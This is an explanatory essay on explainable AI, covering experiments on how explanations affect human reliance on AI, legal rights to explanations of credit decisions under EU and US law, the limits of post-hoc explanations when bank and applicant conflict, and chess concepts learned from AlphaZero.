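Guo and colleagues distinguish between how much an explanation could help in principle, how much people still have to gain, and how much they do gain. To continue the example, suppose a doctor sees the X-rays and the AI's predictions, but orders a biopsy only when she can see a shadow for herself. She misses 20 faint shadows, so she orders 30 biopsies instead of 50. If the disease is as common among patients with faint shadows as among those with clear ones, her average payoff is 0.56. With heatmaps, she notices 10 of the missed shadows, and her average payoff rises to 0.58.

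| Value | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | What an ideal reasoner gains from the patient's data | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Complementary | How much of the data's value people's own decisions leave unused | 0.60 − 0.56 = 0.04 |
| Behavioural | How much better people decide when they have the explanation | 0.58 − 0.56 = 0.02 |

The theoretical value is the same for every explanation method, because it depends only on the decision problem. If the best action is nearly always the same, no explanation can help much. To find the complementary value, researchers give the ideal reasoner only the decisions people made without explanations, and calculate how much the full data would add. They can also add just the explanation to those decisions, to see how much new information it carries. Measuring the behavioural value, which can be negative, requires an experiment that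 shows explanations to a randomly chosen group of people and not to others.

Guo and colleagues estimated the first two values from hospital records of chest X-rays, using blood tests to identify heart dysfunction. The theoretical value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the payoff available without any information, so explanations had room to help. The researchers tried LIME, SHAP and two methods that show a similar patient. One shows the most similar patient with the same prediction, and the other shows the most similar patient with a different prediction. The similar patients carried more information about the disease than LIME or SHAP did, but all four methods carried far less than the X-rays.

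The records contained no biopsy decisions, so Guo and colleagues derived them by applying a rule to the radiologists' reports. The complementary value was also about 0.12, so the derived decisions captured hardly any of the information in the X-rays. This may be due more to the rule than to the radiologists' skill. None of the four explanations on its own added much to those decisions.

The figure of 0.12 isn't a strict limit on what a radiologist could achieve. No two X-rays are identical, so a reasoner who had memorised the records would get every patient right. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues grouped similar X-rays and let the ideal reasoner see only the group. A radiologist who looks at the full image may notice details the grouping removed, and may also have examined the patient.

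### Auditing a model for toxic training data

The unknown state can also be a fact about a model. Guo and colleagues trained one language model on toxic internet comments and another on harmless ones. The task was to read an input and a response, and decide which model had written the response. The explanations described the one to five most important internal features, which a sparse autoencoder had extracted from the model.

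For an ideal reasoner, three features contained nearly all the useful information. The experiment used a language model, Qwen3-14B, rather than people to make the decisions. Its accuracy didn't change with one or two features, but rose by 0.02 with three, 0.03 with four and 0.04 with five. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model had not used all the useful information in the first three. This is a reasonable conclusion about Qwen3-14B, but human auditors might use the features better or worse.

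Only the prompt with features told Qwen3-14B that it was a security analyst, so some of the gain over having no explanation could come from the wording. The wording can't account for the rise from one feature to five, because it was the same in those prompts.

The assumption behind the theorem also may not hold in the audit. The auditor wants to find out which model is running, and the active internal features depend on the model. Two models could give the same response to the same input with different features active. The explanation would then contain information that even an ideal reasoner couldn't get from the input and the response.

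### Fake hotel reviews and beer ratings

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two experiments with human participants. In Lai and Tan's 2019 study, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. In Bansal and colleagues' 2021 study, people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive or negative. The table shows how much each kind of explanation changed participants' accuracy, where 0.10 means ten more correct answers per hundred.

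| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Heatmap of the words that influenced the AI | +0.10 |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Two similar reviews | +0.08 |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Heatmap of randomly chosen words | +0.07 |
| Sentiment of book reviews | Four kinds of highlighting | 0.00 to +0.01 |
| Sentiment of beer reviews | Four kinds of highlighting | −0.02 to 0.00 |

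The random heatmap highlighted words that had nothing to do with the AI's reasoning, yet it produced about two thirds of the gain from the real heatmap. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.07 to 0.13 for the real heatmap and 0.03 to 0.10 for the random one). Most of the benefit may therefore have come from seeing something that looked like an explanation, whatever it highlighted. The highlighting may have made people more willing to follow the AI, which would raise their accuracy if the AI was better at the task than they were.

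*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations hardly changed accuracy in the sentiment task, but made people accept the AI's advice more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

Guo and colleagues attribute the contrast between the tasks to how well people did without explanations. People were poor at spotting deceptive reviews, and their decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretically possible improvement. The real heatmaps and the similar reviews both contained useful information that those decisions lacked. But most people can already tell whether a beer review is positive, and almost none of the explanations in the sentiment task added anything to their decisions. Guo and colleagues say researchers could have predicted the disappointing result by first testing a few people without explanations.

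This account identifies where explanations could improve people's decisions, but it doesn't explain why decisions improved. Random highlighting contains no information about whether a review is deceptive, yet accuracy still rose by 0.07. An explanation with a high complementary value may therefore improve decisions for reasons unrelated to the information it contains, so experiments need a meaningless explanation for comparison.

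### Following the AI or catching its mistakes

Accuracy alone doesn't show how an explanation helped. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, defines appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. The review distinguishes both from trust, which is an attitude. For example, a nurse may distrust a system but still have to use it.

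If a decision has only two options, a person's accuracy depends on how often the AI is right (a) and on how the person responds:

accuracy = a × (share of correct advice followed) + (1 − a) × (share of incorrect advice overridden)

A person can improve the first term simply by agreeing with the AI more often, without getting any better at recognising its mistakes.

Mishra and colleagues found this pattern in an experiment that asked 240 people whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. Participants saw photographs, technical specifications and the advice of an AI that was right 75% of the time. Those who also saw written explanations were about 2.9 percentage points more accurate. They followed correct advice in 74.6% of cases, compared with 69.9% without explanations, and overrode incorrect advice in 37.7% of cases, compared with 40.0% without explanations. The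 small drop in overriding could be due to chance, but the experiment showed no sign that explanations helped people catch the AI's errors.

Average accuracy ranged from 61.8% to 66.9% across the four groups. Someone who always accepted the AI's advice would have scored 75%.

The AI's advice combined the photographs with the specifications, and some participants also saw a separate verdict based on each. Mishra and colleagues expected people to be more careful when the two verdicts conflicted, but conflict hardly changed what people did. Seeing verdicts that agreed made people more likely to follow the AI, even when it was wrong, and the share of incorrect advice they overrode fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. Agreement was no reason for confidence, because the same language model had produced both verdicts and the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not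 the verdicts agreed.

Across all the cars, people who saw the separate verdicts followed correct advice 4.9 percentage points more often and overrode incorrect advice 6.1 points less often. Because the AI was right three times out of four, accuracy still rose by about 2 points, though this gain could be due to chance. If people had reacted the same way to an AI that was right only half the time, their accuracy would have fallen slightly.

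### More persuasive explanations

A language model can also write an explanation to be convincing. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether such explanations affect decisions. They asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also read a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

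Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, although the researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to increase reliance on the AI and reduce accuracy. Only the neutral explanations increased reliance significantly compared with the prediction alone. The somewhat persuasive explanations had a similar effect, but it was not significant. The increase was smaller with extremely persuasive explanations, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing.

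Accuracy did not rise with reliance, even though GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time. In a follow-up analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance occurred when the AI was wrong. People who saw only the prediction were better at sensing when to ignore it. The extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down, even though timing began only after the whole explanation had appeared.

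With the prediction alone, 30% of participants were more accurate than the AI. The share was 31% with neutral explanations and 23% to 24% with persuasive ones. The drop with persuasive explanations could be due to chance, but the results don't support the idea that more convincing explanations lead to better decisions.

### When people can check the answer

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation by revealing them one at a time. Twenty-seven students solved visual puzzles that involved inferring the missing picture in a grid. They first answered each puzzle alone, and could then revise their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation.

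| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any AI help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved the students' accuracy, but only the explanation made them more confident, and it did not make them more accurate. The volunteers who used GPT-4's explanations to predict its answers showed a similar pattern.

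People who have already answered a puzzle twice may be reluctant to change their minds, so this design could understate the benefit of an explanation. A second experiment avoided this problem by giving each of 100 students at most one kind of help. Students without AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles. Students with the AI's answer solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, whether they saw the answer alone or with a written explanation, a heatmap or the AI's estimated probability for each option. The differences between these four groups were not statistically significant.

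The results were very different for questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students ten logical reasoning questions, chosen so that the AI was wrong on four.

| Help | Accuracy | Correct AI answers followed | AI errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
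| With an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| With the AI's own explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Students who read the AI's own explanations were the only group to beat the AI's score of 60%. They followed its correct answers more often and also corrected more of its mistakes, which the explanations for used cars had not achieved. They still missed more than half of the AI's mistakes.

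A likely reason is that a reader can check a verbal argument against the question and notice a step that doesn't follow. A written description of a visual pattern is much harder to check, and a buyer can't verify a car's fair price by reading a paragraph about it. But the two tasks also used different AI models and explanations, so Cohen and colleagues can't say which difference mattered. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the study used ten questions and 20 students in each group.

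In 2024, Fok and Weld argued that explanations rarely improve decisions unless they let people verify the AI's answer. The LSAT result fits this argument. Guo and colleagues think it is too narrow, because an explanation can also help people make better use of what they already know. Suppose a doctor learns that the AI is unreliable on blurred X-rays. She then has a reason to rely on her own examination when the image is blurred, even though knowing this doesn't verify or refute the AI's answer for any patient.

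### Evidence instead of explanations

If people mainly need to be able to check an AI's answer, the evidence behind it may help them more than an account of the AI's reasoning. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied this in a fact-checking task. They showed 208 people eight claims, including one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, an AI gave a verdict and a level of certainty. Participants could open the two documents the AI had used, and they decided whether to use the verdict or do more research.

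One group also read explanations of the verdict, and another read explanations of why the AI was certain or uncertain. A third group saw only a sentence that repeated the verdict and the certainty. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the AI's verdict. Overall, people used it 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong.

Participants reported using the documents in 67.8% of their decisions and the AI's explanations in 51.8%. The figure for explanations includes the group whose "explanation" was only a repetition. In the two groups with real explanations, the figure was about 60%, and people who read explanations of the AI's uncertainty reported using them about as often as the documents.

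Explanations also seem to have replaced some of the checking. Of the participants without a real explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Skipping documents could be efficient if the explanation is an accurate summary, but it is risky if the explanation leaves out something important. Some participants did use the documents to catch faults in the AI's logic.

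Every participant had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents improved decisions. It suggests that people will look at evidence if it is easy to reach. In an earlier study, where an AI's sources were links to other websites, participants clicked on any of them only 22% to 28% of the time. People can also misjudge evidence. Warren and colleagues had removed the sources' names, and some participants treated the presence of statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

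### Results across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment compared people working with an AI to similar people working alone and to the AI alone, and together the experiments provided 370 effect sizes. The analysis expresses differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

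People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). The AI's explanations made no significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers put less effort into explanations and more into how people and AI divide the work.

The relative skill of the people and the AI mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, with a g of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone, with a g of −0.54. One team of researchers had tested several tasks with the same design and an equally accurate AI:

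| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, it is hard to help people with explanations, because those who most need help are also the least able to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

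Explanations may sometimes help even though the analysis found that they made no significant difference. It compared experiments that used explanations with others that didn't, and these also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Explanations might also help in some settings and do harm in others, but the researchers had too few studies to test for this. A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues addressed the question more directly by comparing AI predictions accompanied by explanations with AI predictions alone. According to Mishra and colleagues, it also found no additional benefit from explanations.

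More recent evidence is somewhat more favourable. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a meta-analysis that AI agents run and update. It covers only generative AI, such as language models, and by 26 October 2026 it included 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again outperformed people alone (g = 0.53), and the advantage was significantly larger when the AI gave an explanation.

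Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, because it rests on a comparison between different experiments. They also examined many other characteristics without correcting for the number of comparisons, and their checks of the agents' work were small. Language models may write more useful explanations than earlier methods did, as the LSAT result suggests. But the larger advantage is over people working alone, so explanations could produce it just by persuading people to follow a capable AI more often. Only 171 of the effect sizes included a measurement of the AI alone, and in those cases people with AI still did worse than whichever was better, the person alone or the AI alone (g = −0.35).

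## What must a person be told about a decision made on them?

Doctors and loan officers can use an explanation to make a decision, but a refused loan applicant gets an explanation only after somebody else has decided. She usually can't see the model, the other applicants or even the data the bank holds about her. The information she needs depends on what she wants to do about the refusal.

*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) distinguishes three aims: understanding a decision, contesting it, and getting a different result in future. The table applies them to the applicant with a steady income but no clean repayment record.

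| Aim | What she needs to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the refusal | The main reasons for it | The bank refuses everyone without a clean record, whatever their income |
| Contest it | The data the bank used, where it came from and how the bank used it | A phone company reported that she missed payments in March and April |
| Get a loan next time | A change she can make, and whether it will be enough | The missed payments will drop off her record in two years, and she will then qualify if her income is still steady |

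The counterfactual "a clean record would have got you the loan" helps the applicant understand the refusal. It also gives her a reason to check her record, but it doesn't identify the payments the bank counted as missed, so she might not discover that one of them belongs to someone with the same name. If the record is correct, she can't go back and make the payments on time.

The aims can also call for different counterfactuals. Suppose another applicant would have got the loan if he had owed 3,000 euros less, or if he had been ten years younger. He can reduce his debt before he reapplies. He can't change his age, but the second counterfactual could be evidence of age discrimination.

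The legal scholar Margot Kaminski makes a similar point in a passage quoted in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC. She argues that someone with a right to correct errors has to be able to see them, and someone with a right against discrimination has to see which factors the decision-maker used.

### Automated decisions under European data protection law

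The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Its preamble gives the example of an online credit application being refused automatically. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented, but Article 22(3) then requires it to let her have a human intervene, express her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

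A bank can't necessarily avoid these rules by buying its scores from another company. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer someone a contract.

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR gives people a right to have individual decisions explained, partly because the word "explanation" appears in this context only in the preamble. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ruled that the GDPR does give people this right. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because she had failed an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

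The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company had told CK her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it argued that trade secrets protected it from having to say more. In 2019, an Austrian court found that this information was not enough for her to understand how the company had arrived at the score.

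The information she received also seemed wrong. It showed that she had very good credit, whereas the assessment behind the refusal had found that she couldn't be relied on to pay 10 euros a month.

CK then had to go to another court to get the 2019 ruling enforced. That court appointed an expert, who said the company should disclose at least the following:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
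- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted CK to see a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the information was accurate.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, mainly so that they can express their view and contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company can't refuse to explain a decision because its calculations are complicated.

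The judges suggested that it could be enough, for example, to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This resembles a counterfactual explanation, but the wording is broad enough to cover much more than one alternative. If the company told CK only that she would have passed at another address, she would not learn how her age or sex affected the result. A short account of how the result changes with each of these facts would give her much more to contest.

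The judgment gives CK less help in checking whether an explanation is true. She has a separate right to see her personal data and check that it is correct, and the company has to explain any difference between the "equal weighting" result and the real assessment. But the judges did not require companies to disclose the list of other customers' scores that the expert had proposed. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the judges found this incompatible with the GDPR.

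The dispute then went back to the Austrian court to be decided (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). By then, more than five years had passed since the first court ruled in CK's favour.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Many decisions fall outside the GDPR's rules on automated decisions because a person makes them with the help of a model. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers some of these. It requires the organisation using the AI system to explain the AI system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision (*Article 86*, AI Act Service Desk, a European Commission website).

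The right applies to decisions that are based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also believe that the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as the leasing industry association Leaseurope notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). A refused applicant could therefore use Article 86 even if a loan officer had made the final decision. If another EU law already gives her the same right, that law applies instead.

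It is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had amended it to postpone the main duties for the systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027. The amendment did not change Article 86, which is in a different chapter, so the right has formally applied since August 2026.

However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk has been postponed. The law firm William Fry, in *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), reports that the Commission's draft guidelines confirm the new date. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

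The amended Article 111(2) is a harder obstacle for her. It applies the Act to a high-risk system already in use before the postponed date only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this would let a bank keep using any credit model in use today after December 2027 without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86, as long as the bank didn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case. The amendment doesn't specify how these provisions fit together, so a court may have to decide.

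BEUC wants the Commission to publish guidelines on Article 86 that connect the explanation to the right to complain. People would learn enough from an explanation to recognise a possible breach, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, and report it to the authorities. BEUC also wants organisations to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons if they refuse to explain one.

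### Specific reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law required lenders to explain refusals long before the current debate about AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons, or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she fell short of a qualifying score or its internal standards. The duty applies whether a person or a model made the decision.

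The official commentary on Regulation B requires lenders to give their real reasons, even if the applicant can't see how those reasons relate to repaying a loan. But lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so someone told "insufficient savings" may not learn how much would have been enough.

The commentary also leaves lenders some choice about how to select the reasons. A lender that uses a points system may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who only just passed. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for the length of her credit history and 10 for her savings. The averages are:

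| | Credit history | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| This applicant | 20 | 10 |
| All applicants | 40 | 25 |
| Applicants who just passed | 25 | 35 |

She falls furthest short on credit history (by 20 points) when compared with all applicants, but on savings (by 25 points) when compared with those who just passed. The official commentary accepts both comparisons, so the lender can put either reason first. Feature attributions also depend on the comparison group.

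The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, issued two circulars on how the duty applies to complex models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithms make those reasons hard to identify. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned that lenders using AI should not tick the closest reason on the CFPB's sample form if it doesn't accurately describe why they refused the applicant.

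The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents listed in *Withdrawn Guidance*. The circulars only interpreted the duty, which comes from the Act and Regulation B, so lenders must still give specific reasons. But applicants can no longer cite current CFPB guidance that a complicated model is no excuse for failing to do so.

### Reasons or mechanisms?

Neither European nor American law requires a bank to show an applicant its model's computations. The philosopher John Zerilli thinks this is right. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), he and his colleagues argue that many proposals for explainable AI set a higher standard for machines than for people. We ask a judge to explain a sentence with reasons, such as the seriousness of the crime, rather than an account of what happened in the judge's brain. We then decide whether those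 reasons justify the sentence.

Zerilli and his colleagues argue that we should explain an algorithm's decision much as we explain a person's actions, through beliefs and goals instead of physical workings. They base this on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (2022), Zerilli accepts that this may make explanations less complete, and even less realistic, but thinks the approach is broadly right.

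This fits how people contest decisions. An applicant told that she has too much debt can reply that she repaid it last month. She can't do much with the fact that the 14th unit in the third layer had a weight of 0.37, even if that weight contributed to the refusal.

But a reason can sound acceptable without being the real basis for the decision. A bank might tell an applicant that she has too much debt when the model refused her because of where she lives. People's stated reasons can be wrong too, but a lawyer can question an official and compare the stated reason with the official's other decisions. The GDPR's requirement to explain the principles "actually applied" would mean little if nobody could check a model in a similar way. An applicant may need only the reasons, but someone else has to examine the model to find out whether they are true.

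### When the bank doesn't want to be challenged

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), by Bordt, Finck and colleagues, argues that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable when the provider and the recipient have opposing interests. An engineer who explains her own model to find its faults has no reason to mislead herself, and she can run more tests if two methods disagree. A bank that has refused an applicant would usually prefer an explanation the applicant can't contest, and the bank chooses which one to show.

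Bordt and colleagues argue that the bank can choose which explanation to give because a model's decision has no uniquely correct explanation. If an applicant has neither a steady income nor a clean credit record, the bank could tell him about either obstacle. Suppose the missed payments on his record are an error. If the bank mentions only his income, the explanation is not false, but it gives him no reason to check his record.

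Feature attributions give the bank even more choice. One of the calculations shown earlier gave no weight to the record of the applicant with a steady income and no clean record, although a clean record was all she needed. The bank could defend that calculation as a standard method. Slack and colleagues had to build their biased models to fool LIME and SHAP, but Bordt and colleagues point out that a provider can produce explanations that are hard to contest without designing its model to fool a particular explanation method.

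They also argue that algorithms represent the world too coarsely to support some of the explanations people expect. The loan model's input shows only whether an applicant's record is clean. If the applicant missed two payments because she was in hospital, no explanation of the model can show whether the bank should have made an exception. The right to have a human review her case may help her more than any explanation of the model.

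The argument is weaker when the two sides' interests partly overlap. The bank makes money from customers who repay, so it has some reason to tell an applicant how to qualify next time. It has much less reason to help her prove that its data was wrong or its rule unlawful. The problem is therefore worst when the applicant wants to contest the decision, which the CJEU named as the main purpose of the right to an explanation.

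### Limiting the bank's choice

One reply is to make explanations easier to verify. *ExpProof* (2025), by Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, uses zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that a statement is true that don't reveal the information behind it. A bank first commits to a model and can then prove that an explanation came from it, without disclosing the model. This would stop the bank from inventing an explanation or secretly using a different model to produce it. It would not show that the explanation method was suitable, so a regulator would still have to decide which methods and comparison groups are acceptable.

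Explanations that cover a region, such as the explanation cards proposed by Günther and colleagues, limit the bank in another way. If a bank tells an applicant that everyone with her income and a clean record gets a loan, one refused person who fits that description would prove the statement false. The applicant would probably never meet that person, so someone has to collect and compare cases. A single counterfactual is much harder to disprove, since hardly anyone will match it exactly. The bank could also promise to honour the explanation for a year, which would help the applicant plan even if the model changed.

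An outside auditor could do that. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can already demand all the information they need from a company. With access to the model, an auditor could submit pairs of applications that differ only in age or address and compare the results, without relying on the bank's explanations. An auditor could also have compared what Dun & Bradstreet told CK with the assessment that led to her refusal.

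An audit is better at finding a pattern across thousands of decisions than a mistake in one of them. A model may treat men and women alike and still refuse a woman a loan because her record wrongly lists a missed payment. She is the person most likely to recognise that error, so she needs to see her data even if an auditor has approved the model.

A transparent model, which Rudin prefers, would remove more of the bank's freedom. With the two-input loan model, the bank could give every applicant the whole table of four cases to check their own results against, and it would not need to choose an explanation method. Banks may object that publishing their rules would give away trade secrets or help people manipulate their applications. Manipulation is a greater worry when the model relies on facts that are easy to change but have little to do with repayment than when applicants can improve their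 scores only by paying bills on time.

Summarising the results of even a transparent model involves some choices. The American points system is simple enough to calculate by hand, yet the lender can still choose between two main reasons. Publishing the rules also doesn't show whether the bank applied them to the right facts. The applicant with the steady income would still need to know which payments the bank counted as missed.

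## Can a model teach us something about the world?

Someone refused a loan needs facts about the bank's model and the data it used. A scientist, however, may train a model only because it could reveal something about a disease or a cell that nobody has noticed.

In *Explainable AI-based analysis of human pancreas sections*, Klein, Ziegler and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to tell from microscope images of pancreas tissue whether the donor had type 2 diabetes. They wanted to learn what differs in the tissue, since no known trait lets a pathologist recognise the disease with much certainty. Doctors don't need the prediction itself, because a blood test is much easier than removing pancreas tissue.

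Lipton has this kind of use in mind when he writes that the training objective sometimes serves only as "weak supervision". He compares the real task to unsupervised learning, where the aim is to find structure in examples that come without right answers. The real task for Klein and colleagues was to explore their pancreas images, but these differ in many ways, including the donor's age and how a technician cut the tissue. The diabetes labels steered training towards differences associated with the disease. The supervision is weak because the labels don't indicate what those differences are.

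*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that researchers test most scientific models as predictors for particular tasks, rather than as sources of new concepts.

### Should an explanation be about the model or the world?

In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig contrast a narrow view of explainable AI with a broad one. They illustrate the narrow view with Rudin's definition of "explanation" and the broad view with Lipton's. On the broad view, an explanation can also be about what a model has found in the data.

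Boge and Mosig point out that someone can understand how a model works without understanding what it has learned. An engineer may know how an image classifier is built and trained but not which features of a pancreas it responds to. A scientist looking for discoveries needs to know what those features are.

The dispute is partly about the word "explanation". Rudin could accept that a model led to a finding about diabetes, but call the finding a discovery instead. The two views still differ on what makes an explanation successful. If it only has to be right about the model, Klein and colleagues had finished once they knew which parts of the tissue their networks relied on, but if it has to be right about diabetes, they still had most of the work to do.

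Boge and Mosig quote the philosopher Emily Sullivan, who argued in 2022 that a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon, not the model's complexity, limits how much we can understand through the model. The pneumonia model supports her view, because its rule about asthma was easy to read but misleading about the disease.

### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

Chess is a convenient test of whether people can learn from a model, because the rules are fully known and centuries of recorded games show what people already understand. DeepMind's AlphaZero became much stronger at chess than any person by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts could nevertheless be predicted from AlphaZero's activations.

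In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; preprint 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people don't have.

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which judges positions and suggests moves, with a search that plays out possible continuations. For each position, the researchers compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with several that it rated as worse, and recorded the network's activations along each. They then looked for a list of weights v that gives the preferred continuation a higher total at every step:

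v · z(preferred) > v · z(worse)

Here z is the activation, and the dot means multiplying each number in z by its weight and adding the results. Suppose the activation is (2, 5, 1) on the preferred continuation and (2, 3, 1) on a worse one. The weights (0, 1, 0) give totals of 5 and 3, so the second number reflects something that the preferred continuation increases. Reversing the inequality finds things that the preferred continuation avoids. Schut and colleagues favoured lists in which most weights are zero and treated each list as a candidate concept, without needing anyone to label positions.

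To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, they used positions where two versions of it, slightly different in strength, disagreed about the best move. They then put the candidates through two filters:

- **Teachable:** The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
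- **New:** They ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network. They kept a concept only if the activations from AlphaZero's games consistently reconstructed its weights better than those from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

Out of every 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would survive both filters.

One surviving concept involves a detour. In one position, a grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero moves the bishop further forward, provoking Black into chasing it away with a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out better. That trade is normally bad, and it would lose here if the pawn had not advanced.

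### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the study. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

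| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But results this mixed imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than reported, though it is probably not just luck.

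It is harder to say what the grandmasters learned. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, a player may start looking for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players at this level already search for unusual ideas. Their experiment with the earlier version of AlphaZero gives some reason for doubt. Some of what it learned from one concept's positions was general, since the training also improved its play in randomly chosen positions.

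The researchers compared that training with training on random positions, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters. A larger study could teach half the players one set of concepts and the other half a different set, then test everyone on both sets. If players improved only on the concepts they had studied, a general taste for surprising moves could not explain the result.

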